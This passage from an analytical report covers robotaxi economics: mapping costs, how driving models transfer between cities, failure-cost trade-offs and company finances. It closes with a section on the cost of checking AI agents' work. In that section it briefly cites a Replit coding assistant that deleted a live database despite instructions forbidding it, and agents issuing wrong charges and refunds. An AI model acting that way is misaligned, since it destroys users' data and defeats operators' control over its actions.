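
Waymo says the local peculiarities it has to handle are "becoming fewer with every city". That is plausible, but the company gives no counts.

Depots are probably the hardest item to make cheaper. *Regulating Robotaxis* points out that the company pays for every mile its cars drive between the depot and their passengers, whereas Uber's drivers pay for their own commutes. The company therefore wants a site near the centre of demand, where land is expensive. It can pass some of the cost to a partner. Uber cleans and repairs Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin. Pony.ai's partners finance vehicles and run local operations, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026), an analysis of the company. Partners will want a return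 on their money, so these arrangements don't eliminate the cost.

Growing within a city is easier because the depot, staff and permits are already there. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within one week in October, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

### What a detailed map does and why it ages

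A prior map is one that the company makes before its cars start driving themselves. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes such maps as accurate to the inch, with the exact positions of crossings, traffic lights, signs and barriers. A car can work out its position within the lane by matching its sensor readings to the map. The map also shows the road layout where the sensors cannot see it, such as behind a lorry or round a corner.

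*The development and application of Taiwan HD Maps* (Hsieh, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how surveyors make a high-definition (HD) map. They plan the routes, measure fixed reference points, scan the road with lidar and turn the scans into lane lines, stop lines and signs. They then check the result against a standard. Software can do much of the labelling, with people correcting its mistakes.

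No robotaxi company seems to publish what it spends on mapping a city, and no measured cost per mile of road appears to be public. Hsieh and colleagues list what drives the cost, including the required precision, the scale and the local rules, but give no price. Driving the streets is probably a small part of it. If a city has 5,000 miles of streets and a car covers each one ten times, the driver's labour comes to about $100,000 at the $2 a mile assumed earlier. Most of the money probably goes to processing and checking the data and keeping the map current.

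Legal requirements can add to the cost of entering new territory. The Nanjing municipal government's trial rules for detailed maps, *南京市智能网联汽车高精度地图管理规定*, classify automated cars' collection of road coordinates, images and lidar scans as surveying, which is a regulated activity in China.

Roads change slowly, but a fleet drives enough miles to encounter changes often. *Trust, but Verify* (2022) divided several cities into tiles 30 metres square and counted those where the lane layout or a crossing changed within five months. The share ranged from 0.7 tiles per 1,000 in the most stable city to 6.8 in the least stable. The chance of encountering a changed tile at any given moment was about 5.5 in 100,000. If that chance applies to each tile a car enters, a car with an outdated map would encounter a change about once every 340 miles, and a fleet driving four million miles a week would encounter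 nearly 12,000. Most would be harmless, but a car that relied on its map over its sensors could stop in the wrong place or follow a lane that no longer exists.

The company therefore has to decide how fresh the map should be. *Recruiting Heterogeneous Crowdsource Vehicles for Updating a High-definition Map* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the harm from an old map grows with the square of its age, and that the company can pay passing cars to report changes. The cheapest policy is to pay nobody while the map is fresh and start recruiting cars once its age passes a threshold. In a simpler version with regular updates, the best interval grows with the cube root of the price of an update. If an update costs eight times as much, the company should update half as often, and the combined cost of updates and stale maps quadruples.

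Maps are cheaper to keep current in busy places. A robotaxi can record changes on every street it uses, so a company can update its map of a dense city with little extra driving. On a country road with two trips a week, it may have to send a car specially. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, instead collects map data from its customers' cars. According to Mobileye's *The Why and How of Making HD Maps for Automated Vehicles*, each car sends about 10 kilobytes per kilometre.

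### Driving with a lighter map

Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, try to avoid most of the mapping cost. Wayve's system uses a comparatively basic map and learns about its surroundings mainly from live sensor data, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*. Tesla also does without a detailed map of each city. Karpathy described such maps as infrastructure when he worked at Tesla, and ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International likewise compared them to the petrol stations that engines depend on.

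A company with a lighter map avoids the cost of the survey and much of the upkeep, and it can add a small town without first mapping every street. But the car then has to interpret each junction correctly from what its sensors can see at that moment, with no stored layout to fall back on if snow covers the lane markings or a bus hides a stop line. A detailed map doesn't show cones put out that morning, either. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes even though the company maps its roads in detail.

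Models can also learn the layout of particular streets without anyone drawing a map. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examined research models that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. On streets covered by their training drives, two of the models predicted road layouts that were hidden from every camera. They did so much less accurately when they had trained on other streets. A third model, which had no mapping task, also drove worse on unfamiliar streets.

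A lighter-map system may therefore still depend on data from each city. Its stored layout is spread through the model's weights, so when a city moves a crossing, engineers would have to retrain the model instead of simply editing the layout. Nobody has published the same test for Tesla's or Wayve's software, which trains on far more varied data.

### Why failures can rise on arrival

A new city can differ in its weather, signs, driving customs and road types. In the fault model used earlier, each difference may bring faults that no previous mile could have triggered.

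Suppose a city brings 50 new faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100,000 local miles. On arrival, those faults alone cause a failure every 2,000 miles, however good the company's record elsewhere. After 300,000 supervised miles, engineers would have found about 47 of them, and the rate would have fallen to one failure every 40,000 miles. Twenty test cars could drive that far in 12 weeks, and their safety drivers would cost about $600,000.

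If the faults were ten times rarer, the same search would cost $6 million and take more than two years. Few companies would wait that long. A small driverless service lets a company look for the rarer faults while earning some revenue, and it limits how many people are exposed to them.

Pony.ai's entry into Zagreb shows that a company may start driverless trials in a new city after little local driving. It launched a ride service there in April 2026 and began driverless trials with invited passengers in September, according to its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026). By the end of October its cars had driven a little over 200,000 kilometres in the city, or about 124,000 miles. A local fault that causes a failure every 100,000 miles on average would have a 29% chance of not appearing in that distance.

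### How well driving models transfer between cities

Standard benchmarks can hide how much worse a model performs on unfamiliar streets. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses drives recorded in four cities, lay within four metres of a training scene. They split the data again so that the training and test areas did not overlap, then compared versions of each model trained on the old and new splits, using scenes that neither version had trained on. Three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when the streets were new to them. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

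Most of the loss came from complete failures, scenes that scored zero. Their share rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for one model, from 2.7% to 5.5% for another and from 12.1% to 15.1% for the third. The remaining scenes lost at most 1.4 points. If the same pattern held on the road, an operator's cars would drive normally most of the time but fail up to about twice as often, which matters more for supervision than a small general decline.

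Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh from the training data, and two models then scored about 11 points lower there and less than one point lower elsewhere. An earlier team found no drop in a similar test of another model, but that test used partly re-rendered scenes, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Moving from Boston to Singapore is a harder test because traffic in Singapore drives on the left. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that the average path error of a model trained only in Boston rose from 0.61 metres there to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. The Boston rate is too low to support an exact ratio, but collisions clearly increased. Adjusting the model while it drove removed between 8% and 46% of that increase.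 *RoCA* (2025), which tests a training method designed for new places, reports less than half the collision rate of an ordinary model on the same move from Boston to Singapore.

Simulated practice on the new city's roads seems to help much more. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density. They filled it with copies of a Boston-trained driving program, which practiced reaching goals without colliding or leaving the road. The program's success rate rose from 42% to over 90% without training on recordings of Singapore drivers.

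Each test lasted only nine seconds and left out perception errors, because the program received the positions of nearby cars and lanes directly. A failure rate of nearly one in ten is far too high for a taxi. But the result suggests that road layout causes much of the loss, and that a lane map can replace some expensive local driving. Wang and colleagues call such maps inexpensive, while Hsieh and colleagues stress their high cost. Both can be right, because a simulator needs the lanes and their directions but not the exact position of every kerb.

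Training on local examples also helps. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tested a planner with four specialised versions in three unfamiliar areas of Japan. Always choosing the best of the four versions reduced the average sideways deviation by only 0.9 metres. Further training that included 20 scenes from one of the new areas reduced it from 12.4 metres to 6.9, and deviation fell in the other two areas too. The measure is crude, since a car that plans to stay almost still also scores well on it. In a separate test across other cities, similar training improved the planned paths but made the simulated driving worse.

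Variety in training data seems to matter more than volume. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, trained models to predict traffic and measured their error on scenes from Miami and Austin. A model trained on 63,000 scenes from a mix of places had lower error than one trained on 200,000 scenes from a single source. The study tested prediction, not driving, but it supports Waymo's view that each city makes the next one easier.

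Driving without local data probably has limits when the next city is in another country. Wang and colleagues note that Wayve's large models could drive without local data in cities close to those they had trained on, but needed recordings of local driving where traffic patterns were very different.

### Spreading the entry cost over miles

Suppose entering a city costs $50 million (an invented figure) and each car then drives 50,000 miles a year for five years. The table shows the entry cost per mile driven. The last column assumes 40% of miles are empty, roughly the share in San Francisco.

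| Cars in the city | Miles in five years | Entry cost per mile | Entry cost per paid mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | $2.00 | $3.33 |
| 300 | 75 million | 67 cents | $1.11 |
| 1,000 | 250 million | 20 cents | 33 cents |
| 3,000 | 750 million | 7 cents | 11 cents |

If a company enters a new territory with 300 cars, entry costs more per mile than Waymo's most expensive vehicle does. With only 100 cars, entry costs as much as putting a driver in every car, which cancels the savings from going driverless.

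The figure for 3,000 cars is optimistic because a larger fleet needs more depots. If half of the $50 million pays for depots and that half grows in proportion to the fleet, setting up for 3,000 cars would cost $275 million, or 37 cents a mile. A larger fleet lowers the cost per mile only for the fixed part, such as software work and permits.

This explains why companies start in large, dense cities. More people want rides there, so the city can support more cars, and the next passenger is usually close by, which cuts empty miles. Wealthy districts are attractive because residents can pay higher fares, although *Regulating Robotaxis* notes that those residents are also more likely to own cars.

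Sunny cities cost less to enter because snow and heavy rain bring new faults to find, and they stop the service while the operator still has to pay for the depot. If bad weather closed a city for 60 days a year, the entry cost for 300 cars would rise from 67 cents a mile to 80.

Rural areas have nearly every disadvantage. Trips are far apart, so cars drive more miles empty, and traffic on many roads is fast. Mapping costs depend on the miles of road, but revenue depends on the number of trips, and reference points are harder and more expensive to survey in remote places. To bring the cost of entry down to 20 cents a mile with only 100 cars, a company would have to spend $5 million on opening instead of $50 million. Lighter maps could matter most here, provided the cars are reliable enough without detailed ones.

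### How far the services have spread

Waymo had 13 operating areas in November 2026, according to Aguilar Prieto. It had allowed freeway driving in five of them (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin) before it withdrew from freeways that month. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gave the total as 14 cities in September, as did Waymo. The totals may differ because they group neighbouring places differently. Nearly all of the cities are in the South or California, and Denver is the only one with long, snowy winters.

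| Company | Reach | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13 operating areas (November 2026) | 4,488 cars |
| Baidu | 30 cities (October 2026) | Not comparable |
| Pony.ai | Target of 20 cities by the end of 2026 | 2,768 cars |
| WeRide, another Chinese developer | More than 60 cities in 13 countries (July 2026) | Over 1,800 cars |

Pony.ai has also joined two separate areas of Guangzhou into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres, nearly nine times the size of San Francisco. That lets its cars carry passengers on long trips between the Nansha district and the city centre.

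City counts are a poor guide to the scale of service in each place. Waymo averages about 345 cars per area and WeRide about 30 per city. At 30 cars, the assumed $50 million would come to $6.67 a mile, so WeRide must either spend far less to enter each city or count many where it runs only a small trial. Huxiu warns that the companies count their fleets differently, and that Pony.ai's reported profit per car in Guangzhou and Shenzhen leaves out the cost of starting up in new cities.

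## When the costs add up to a profit

A robotaxi company makes a profit when its fares cover the cars, the people who support them, the failures that still happen, and a share of what it spent on entering cities and developing the software. For each mile a car drives, with or without a passenger:

profit per mile = u × F − V − S − C − λ × L − E/m − D/M

F is the fare per paid mile, and u is the share of miles that passengers pay for. V is the vehicle cost, S the supervision cost and C the servicing cost, which covers cleaning, charging, repairs and depots. λ is the number of failures per mile and L is the average cost of each, so λ × L is the expected failure cost per mile. E is the cost of entering a city, which the company spreads over the m miles it drives there. D is the development cost, which it spreads over the M miles it drives everywhere.

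The table gives rough numbers for the terms. The fare and the servicing cost are invented. The vehicle cost is for Waymo's Ojai over five years, and the supervision cost is the earlier estimate for Waymo's remote agents. *Here at last the evolution of the robotaxi*, a report by the consultancy BCG, puts the cost of entering a new American city at $15 million to $30 million, less than the $50 million assumed earlier. The middle of that range comes to 22 cents a mile for a fleet of 300 cars that each drive 1,300 miles a week for five years.

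| Term | Value per mile driven | What improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Fares (u × F) | $1.80, from $3 a paid mile with 60% of miles paid | Fewer empty miles, or higher fares |
| Vehicle | 37 cents | Scale, through cheaper parts |
| Supervision | 9 cents | Reliability, and scale while the pool of agents is small |
| Servicing | 50 cents | Neither reliability nor scale, for the most part |
| Expected failures | 22 cents | Reliability |
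| Entry | 22 cents | Scale within the city |
| Development | Depends on the fleet | Scale |

Before entry and development, this car earns 62 cents a mile. Companies call that margin its unit economics.

Perfect software would save the 31 cents that supervision and failures cost. Halving the empty miles from 40% to 20% would bring in another 60 cents. Empty miles fall as a service gets busier, but Waymo's share was above 40% even in San Francisco, one of America's densest cities. Servicing costs are also hard to cut. *Regulating Robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo was asking DoorDash drivers to shut the doors of its cars.

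Competition limits what robotaxis can charge. They compete with Uber and Lyft drivers, who may earn less than the minimum wage in the United States, according to Walker Smith and Wansley. Passengers may not pay extra for automation either. Leah Kaplan's dissertation, *AI Behind the Wheel*, reports a 2021 survey of 1,694 people around Washington, D.C., who would on average pay a premium for automated rides only when an attendant was on board. Most people had not yet had a chance to try a robotaxi, but the survey suggests that a company that removes its monitors could lose some fare revenue while saving their wages.

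Development makes up most of the total cost until the fleet is very large. Suppose development costs $2 billion a year (an invented figure) and each car drives 1,300 miles a week.

| Cars | Development cost per mile | Profit per mile before entry costs | Profit per mile after entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | $7.40 | −$6.78 | −$7.00 |
| 20,000 | $1.48 | −$0.86 | −$1.08 |
| 50,000 | $0.59 | $0.03 | −$0.19 |
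| 100,000 | $0.30 | $0.32 | $0.10 |

If fares fell by 20%, the fleet needed to cover running and development costs alone would rise from about 48,000 cars to 114,000.

### How far it pays to cut failures

Every nine costs money, and no number of nines brings the failure rate to zero, so at some point another nine costs more than the failures it prevents. Suppose each nine costs the same amount, k, as in Karpathy's equal-work rule. Cutting the failure rate from a starting value λ₀ to λ then costs k × log₁₀(λ₀/λ), and the remaining failures cost λ × L × M over the life of the system.

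Adding the two gives the total cost. Its derivative with respect to λ is −k/(2.3 × λ) + L × M, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. The derivative is zero, and the total cost lowest, at

λ* = k / (2.3 × L × M)

If each nine costs $500 million, each failure costs $1 million and the system will drive a billion miles, λ* is one failure per 4.6 million miles. The table starts from one failure per 100,000 miles.

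| Failure rate reached | Cost of the nines | Cost of remaining failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 miles | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| One per million miles | $500 million | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| One per 4.6 million miles | $832 million | $217 million | $1.05 billion |
| One per 10 million miles | $1 billion | $100 million | $1.1 billion |
| One per 100 million miles | $1.5 billion | $10 million | $1.51 billion |

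A company that will drive ten times as many miles should accept one-tenth the failure rate, or one failure per 46 million miles. It pays for one more nine, but its total failure cost, λ* × L × M, is still $217 million because it always equals k/2.3. Its failure cost per mile falls from 22 cents to 2 cents. Companies with large fleets therefore have a commercial reason to be safer than those with small ones, and they pay less per mile for that safety.

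In this example, stopping one nine short of λ* adds about $1.45 billion to the total cost, while going one nine too far adds about $305 million. A company unsure of its numbers should therefore lean towards the lower failure rate.

L varies so much between kinds of failure that each kind needs its own calculation. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for delivery robots, prices them separately. It charges a refund for a failed delivery, estimates the cost of a pedestrian's injury from the impact speed, and prices broken bollards, mailboxes, bins and windows at what a city pays to replace them. For a robotaxi's request for help, L might be 50 cents. With the same k and M, the cheapest rate would be one request every 2.3 miles, about twice as often as Cruise's cars asked. Cutting help requests tenfold surely costs less than cutting crashes tenfold, so a real company would make requests rarer than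 this.

The formula leaves out a good deal:

- The price of a nine may rise. The command and control system described earlier would have needed about eight times as many repairs for its next nine. If k grows in this way, the best stopping point comes sooner.
- The company has to decide before it knows M. If it plans for a billion miles and drives 100 million, it has paid for a nine it did not need.
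- The money for repairs goes out years before the savings arrive, and failures keep happening while engineers work.
- Removing a monitor saves a lump sum. At $2 a mile over a billion miles, the wages come to $2 billion, enough to pay for four nines. A company might therefore go well past λ* to reach the point where the monitor can leave.
- L includes only what the company pays. If other people bear half the cost of each failure, the company's λ* is twice the rate that would be best for everyone.
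- A failure can cost more than its own damage. After the closed-lane entries, Waymo lost freeway revenue in every market where it offered freeway rides, so L grows with the business.

It is also hard to know when a company has met the target. Under the rule of three, it would need about 14 million miles without a failure to show that its rate is below one per 4.6 million miles.

### Studies of cost per mile

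Early estimates of robotaxi costs varied widely. The Truth About Cars' *Study Says Autonomous Taxis Will Cost Users More Than Car Ownership* (2020) describes an estimate of at least $1.58 a mile, more than it cost to own a used car in a city. According to Kaplan's dissertation, researchers in the older work had poor figures for the price of the technology and for the labour a robotaxi service needs.

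Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, tried to fix the second problem by building itemized cost models for an ordinary taxi service and a robotaxi service. To find out which jobs remain without a driver, they observed commercial robotaxi services, read company and regulatory documents, and interviewed 27 experts in operations and regulation. Nurullaeva collected data on ordinary taxis from existing companies, according to George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024).

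They found that labour remained a significant cost, far higher than earlier studies had estimated, but that a robotaxi still cost less to operate than a traditional taxi. Moving the work to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, so a service that employed 100 frontline workers would still need 24 to 43, who would tend to earn higher wages.

The result was most sensitive to how much each car is used and how far it drives in a year. Costs also rose steeply when each worker covered few vehicles, but companies reached most of the economies of scale fairly quickly. Similarly, in the earlier supervision figures, going from one car per person to ten saves $1.80 a mile, while going from ten to 100 saves only another 18 cents.

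Kaplan and colleagues made their estimate before today's fleets existed, so their staffing ratios describe much smaller operations. Waymo has 70 remote agents for 3,000 cars, which suggests that remote assistance has since become a small labour cost, though the cost of its cleaners, mechanics and charging staff may not have fallen similarly.

In *The road to affordable autonomous mobility*, McKinsey expects early robotaxis to cost more than ride-hailing with a driver when all costs are included, but thinks the cost per mile could fall by more than half between 2025 and 2030. Its result for the present is less favourable than that of Kaplan and colleagues, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks because they compared operating costs with those of a traditional taxi, while McKinsey compared full costs with those of Uber-style services, whose drivers use their own cars.

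McKinsey's forecast relies on cheaper chips, higher mileage and larger operations. In *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026), the Eno Center for Transportation doubts that such savings will remove human drivers from the market soon. It argues that high fixed costs confine robotaxis to limited areas, and that robotaxis will operate alongside ride-hailing drivers and private cars, each with its own cost structure.

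### What the companies' accounts show

Pony.ai has published the most detail about the economics of individual cars. It announced that its newest robotaxis had broken even in Guangzhou in November 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026. According to Huxiu, the break-even calculation covers depreciation of the car and its equipment, charging, maintenance, remote assistance, insurance and ground crew. It excludes research, new cities and overseas expansion. In the profit equation, the company has counted everything up to λ × L and left out E and D.

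The evidence behind the Guangzhou announcement was thin. According to a footnote in Pony AI (2025), the city's figures are two-week averages from soon after the new model entered service, too short a period to show a slow season or the repair bills of an ageing car. *Is There a Path for Pony AI to Achieve Profitability?*, from the news aggregator Briefly, gives daily revenue per car as RMB 299 in Guangzhou, from 23 orders, and RMB 338 in Shenzhen. The Guangzhou figure is about $45, or just under $2 an order.

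At that fare, Waymo's estimated 88 cents of remote help per ride would take nearly half the revenue. Pony.ai can break even only because it has much lower wages and cheaper cars. A car that cost $40,000 (an assumed price) loses $22 of value a day if depreciated over five years and $14 a day over eight, and the difference is almost a fifth of its daily revenue.

Pony.ai's management has said that 100 robotaxis need only three people for daily operations. Huxiu notes that nobody has explained whether this includes remote assistance and engineering support. At that ratio, the 2,768 cars the company had in September 2026 would need about 83 people, or about 400 if each of the 83 is a post staffed around the clock. Pony.ai had 481 operations employees at the end of 2025, some of whom may work on trucks.

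Pony.ai as a whole still loses money. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $44.6 million and gross profit of $7.9 million, but it spent $60.1 million on research and development and had an operating loss of $68.7 million. Its net loss was $136.3 million, about twice the operating loss, mainly because its investments fell in value.

Cars that only break even contribute nothing towards that overhead, however many the company adds. If each car made a profit of $9 a day, a fifth of the Guangzhou revenue, Pony.ai would need about 83,000 of them to cover one quarter's operating loss. Higher fares overseas may help more than adding cars, and the company says it is focusing its European expansion on places with higher fares.

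WeRide announced in November 2026 that its Guangzhou service had positive unit economics as well. WeRide's third-quarter results (2026) report 21 orders per car per day, but Ifeng's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026) notes that the company gave no profit or loss per vehicle. The Guangzhou service is also a small part of the business. Robotaxi revenue passed RMB 100 million for the first time, but more than 90% of it came from abroad, leaving roughly RMB 10 million for China, about 3% of the company's total revenue.

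Abroad, WeRide supplies technology and remote support while local partners pay for the cars and most of the operations. This helps explain its 43% gross margin, compared with Pony.ai's 17.8%. But WeRide's margin excludes the costs its partners pay, so it can't be used to judge whether the taxis are profitable. Pony.ai has a similar arrangement with some partners and books revenue when it delivers cars to them. Huxiu warns that partners who cannot find enough passengers will not order more cars.

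| Company or division, third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Robotaxi profit or loss shown separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai | $44.6 million | $68.7 million | No |
| WeRide | $48.0 million | About $55 million | No |
| Alphabet's Other Bets, which includes Waymo | $372 million | $2.05 billion | No |

WeRide's operating loss here is its gross profit minus the research, administrative and selling expenses listed in Red Star Capital's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). Baidu's robotaxi business is missing because the figures Huxiu cites from Baidu's quarterly report concern growth, such as a rise of about 170% in one quarter in orders for its fully driverless service in Shenzhen. Huxiu says that more orders and more cities don't amount to an advantage in profit.

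Waymo's finances are the hardest to see because they are reported as part of the Other Bets division, which also sells internet services and contains several other businesses. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that the division's operating loss had grown from $1.43 billion to $2.05 billion in a year, while its revenue rose 8%. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, an average of about 290,000 a week, and more than 400,000 a week by February 2026, so its fare revenue has probably grown much faster than 8%.

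Dividing the division's loss by four million Waymo miles a week gives $39 a mile. The true loss per mile is probably much lower, since the fleet has grown since February and other businesses account for some of the loss. But even a quarter of $39 would be many times what a passenger pays per mile.

Some of these numbers deserve more trust than others.

| Kind of figure | Who decides what it includes | Audited? |
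|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue and loss | Accounting rules | Yes |
| Quarterly revenue and loss | Accounting rules | No |
| Adjusted loss | The company, which lists its adjustments | No |
| Unit economics of a city | The company | No |

Even figures that follow accounting rules depend partly on judgement. From July 2026, WeRide extended the assumed life of its data-centre equipment to six years, which lowered that quarter's research expenses without changing the cash it had spent. Its administrative costs fell 86%, largely because departing employees gave up share awards that the company had already counted as an expense. Its net loss of RMB 310 million had barely changed from a year earlier, but excluding share awards, the loss was 22% larger.

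### Price of expansion or permanent overhead

Investors who back these companies see the losses as the price of growth. On this view, a firm pays for software, cars and entry into new cities before it collects fares, so its accounts look worst when it expands fastest. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that Waymo intends to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, up from about 4,000. It will pay for some of them with its first loan, of $5 billion. At the Ojai's estimated price, the extra 16,000 cars would cost about $2 billion.

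The loan's cost per mile depends heavily on fleet growth. Its interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026). That premium alone costs about $260 million a year, or 97 cents a mile across 4,000 cars and 19 cents a mile across 20,000. Lenders evidently expect repayment, although Alphabet's ownership may reassure them as much as Waymo's own prospects do.

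Pony.ai's accounts support the optimistic reading best. Its revenue rose 75% in a year while its operating expenses rose only 3%, so its operating loss fell from 274% of revenue to 154%. If gross profit kept growing 70% a year and operating expenses stayed flat, it would cover them in a little over four years. The company had $1.15 billion in cash and similar assets and used $78 million in the quarter. At that pace the money would last almost four years, and longer if the losses shrink.

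The pessimistic reading is that the costs outside the car never shrink enough. Roads change, each city needs a depot and people to run it, and competition forces every company to keep spending on research. WeRide currently fits this reading better. Over the year, its quarterly gross profit grew by about RMB 82 million and its research spending by about RMB 149 million. Its cash and similar assets fell by RMB 2.47 billion in nine months, to RMB 4.66 billion. At that pace the money would last 17 months, but losses over the period were only about RMB 1.1 billion, so operations cannot account for the whole fall. The chief financial officer says the money will last more than four years.

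Cruise is often cited as a robotaxi business whose costs were too high. On the earlier figures, its operations staff may have cost more per mile than drivers. General Motors folded the company into its work on driver assistance, which Walker Smith and Wansley see as a return to selling cars instead of rides. As with Tesla's driver assistance, that removes S from the manufacturer's accounts. But Cruise stopped after a crash and a scandal over misleading regulators, when its fleet was small and its service was new. Its end shows that an owner can lose patience before a service reaches scale, but leaves open whether scale would have been enough to make it profitable.

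The two readings differ mainly over whether development spending levels off. Pony.ai's spending did for a year, partly because it had paid to design a new vehicle the year before. Accounts for a long-running service in one city, including its depots and a share of continuing software work, would be better evidence than any company total. Waymo has run its service around Phoenix for years and could supply them.

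### Trucks

Driverless trucks would save less per mile than robotaxis but could save more per day. A truck driver paid $30 an hour costs 50 cents a mile at 60 mph, a quarter of what a city taxi driver on the same wage costs at 15 mph. American rules allow a truck driver 11 hours of driving before a long rest, but a driverless truck that ran 20 hours a day would cover 1,200 miles and save $600 in wages, compared with about $370 a day for a robotaxi. It would also spread the cost of its sensors over far more miles and have no passengers to clean up after.

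Freight routes between depots are easier to choose and map than a whole city, but a loaded truck does more damage when it crashes. If a failure costs $10 million instead of $1 million, λ* falls to one per 46 million miles, which requires another nine of reliability.

Pony.ai took in slightly more revenue from trucks than from robotaxis in the third quarter of 2026, $18.0 million against $17.8 million, and truck revenue had grown 76% in a year. In 2025, trucks brought in 45% of its revenue. Huxiu describes them as the business that sustained the company while robotaxis earned little. The logistics group Sinotrans accounted for about 73% of that truck revenue, so much of the growth depends on one customer. Pony.ai doesn't report a separate profit for trucks, and it was only beginning to deploy its fully driverless light trucks with customers. Its freight revenue therefore shows demand for the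 service, but is little evidence of how much removing the driver saves.

An earlier trucking company, Starsky Robotics, did not get that far. It ran a truck on a Florida highway with nobody on board in 2019 and closed the following year. Its co-founder Stefan Seltz-Axmacher explained why in *The End of Starsky Robotics* (2020). He argued that as a driving model improves, examples of what it still gets wrong become harder to find, so each improvement costs more than the last. In the formula for λ*, this means k rises with each added nine of reliability. He also complained that investors cared more about new features than about safety work, and called it an open secret that robotaxis had no business model.

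Starsky's founder is not a neutral source on why his company ran out of money, and the break-even claims from Guangzhou weaken his last point, at least for running costs. His account of rising costs agrees with the reliability data from older software, though he gave no figures. Starsky had planned to use its software on the highway and have remote drivers handle the streets at each end. This would have avoided the hardest nines of reliability but required paying those drivers on every trip.

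## Software agents and the cost of checking their work

Companies that use software agents have to pay people to check the agents' work, much as Starsky would have paid its remote drivers. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps it chooses itself, such as searching files, editing code or issuing a refund. It needs no depot, sensors or road map, so the checkers' wages can exceed all its other costs.

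### How errors add up over a task

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and one wrong step makes the whole task fail. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability sⁿ. A hundred-step task succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 90% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable.

| Steps in the task | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
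|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

To succeed as often on a task ten times as long, an agent needs one more nine of reliability per step. An agent that does well on short tasks can therefore fail on most long ones, even if it is just as reliable at each step.

Real agents often do better than this calculation implies because they repair some of their mistakes. If an agent finds and fixes nine in ten of its own errors, its success rate per step effectively rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it completes the hundred-step task 90% of the time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, and most models scored nearly as well as before. But a broken tool usually returns an error message, unlike a refund of the wrong amount. In the same tests,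 wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model.

The steps of a task also depend on each other. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, studied a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchasing cases and classed 72.2% of the steps as predictable enough for an agent to take alone. The average case has a little over five steps. If predictable steps were distributed at random, a case of that length would have about an 18% chance of containing only predictable steps. But 49.6% of all cases contained only predictable steps, partly because many cases are short and partly because a purchase that starts on a routine path tends to stay on it.

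Dependence between steps can also do harm, because an agent that misreads the request at the first step may carry out the next 99 perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, whereas *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

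### The cost of one accepted result

Suppose an agent's attempt at a task costs a firm R to run and K to check, and is right with probability p. The firm discards wrong results and tries again. If the checker is perfect and retries are independent, the firm needs 1/p attempts on average, so an accepted result costs an average of (R + K)/p.

If an agent costs $2 to run, a person's check costs $30, and half of all attempts succeed, each successful result costs $64 on average. If a $1 automatic test does the checking instead, the average falls to $6.

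| Chance that an attempt is right | Cost with a $30 check | Cost with a $1 test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $64 | $6.00 |
| 80% | $40 | $3.75 |
| 95% | $34 | $3.16 |
| 100% | $32 | $3.00 |

If each attempt costs $2 to run and $30 to check, an agent that succeeds half the time costs $64 per correct result. Making the model free to run would save only $4 of that, and even a perfect agent would cost $32 per result. If an employee could do the whole job for $50, the agent saves money only when its success rate is above 64%.

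Retries help only when the failures are partly random. Suppose two agents both average a 50% success rate, but one has a 50% chance on every attempt, while the other always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. With the $1 test and a limit of five attempts, the first agent finishes 97% of the tasks at $6 per finished task. The second finishes half of them at $18 per finished task, because the firm pays for five attempts on every task the agent cannot do.

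Checkers also make mistakes. If a check passes a share m of wrong results, and each of those later costs the firm L, the firm accepts an attempt with probability p + (1 − p)m. One accepted result then costs

(R + K + (1 − p) × m × L) / (p + (1 − p) × m)

The table assumes that a person misses 2% of wrong results and the automatic test misses 10%.

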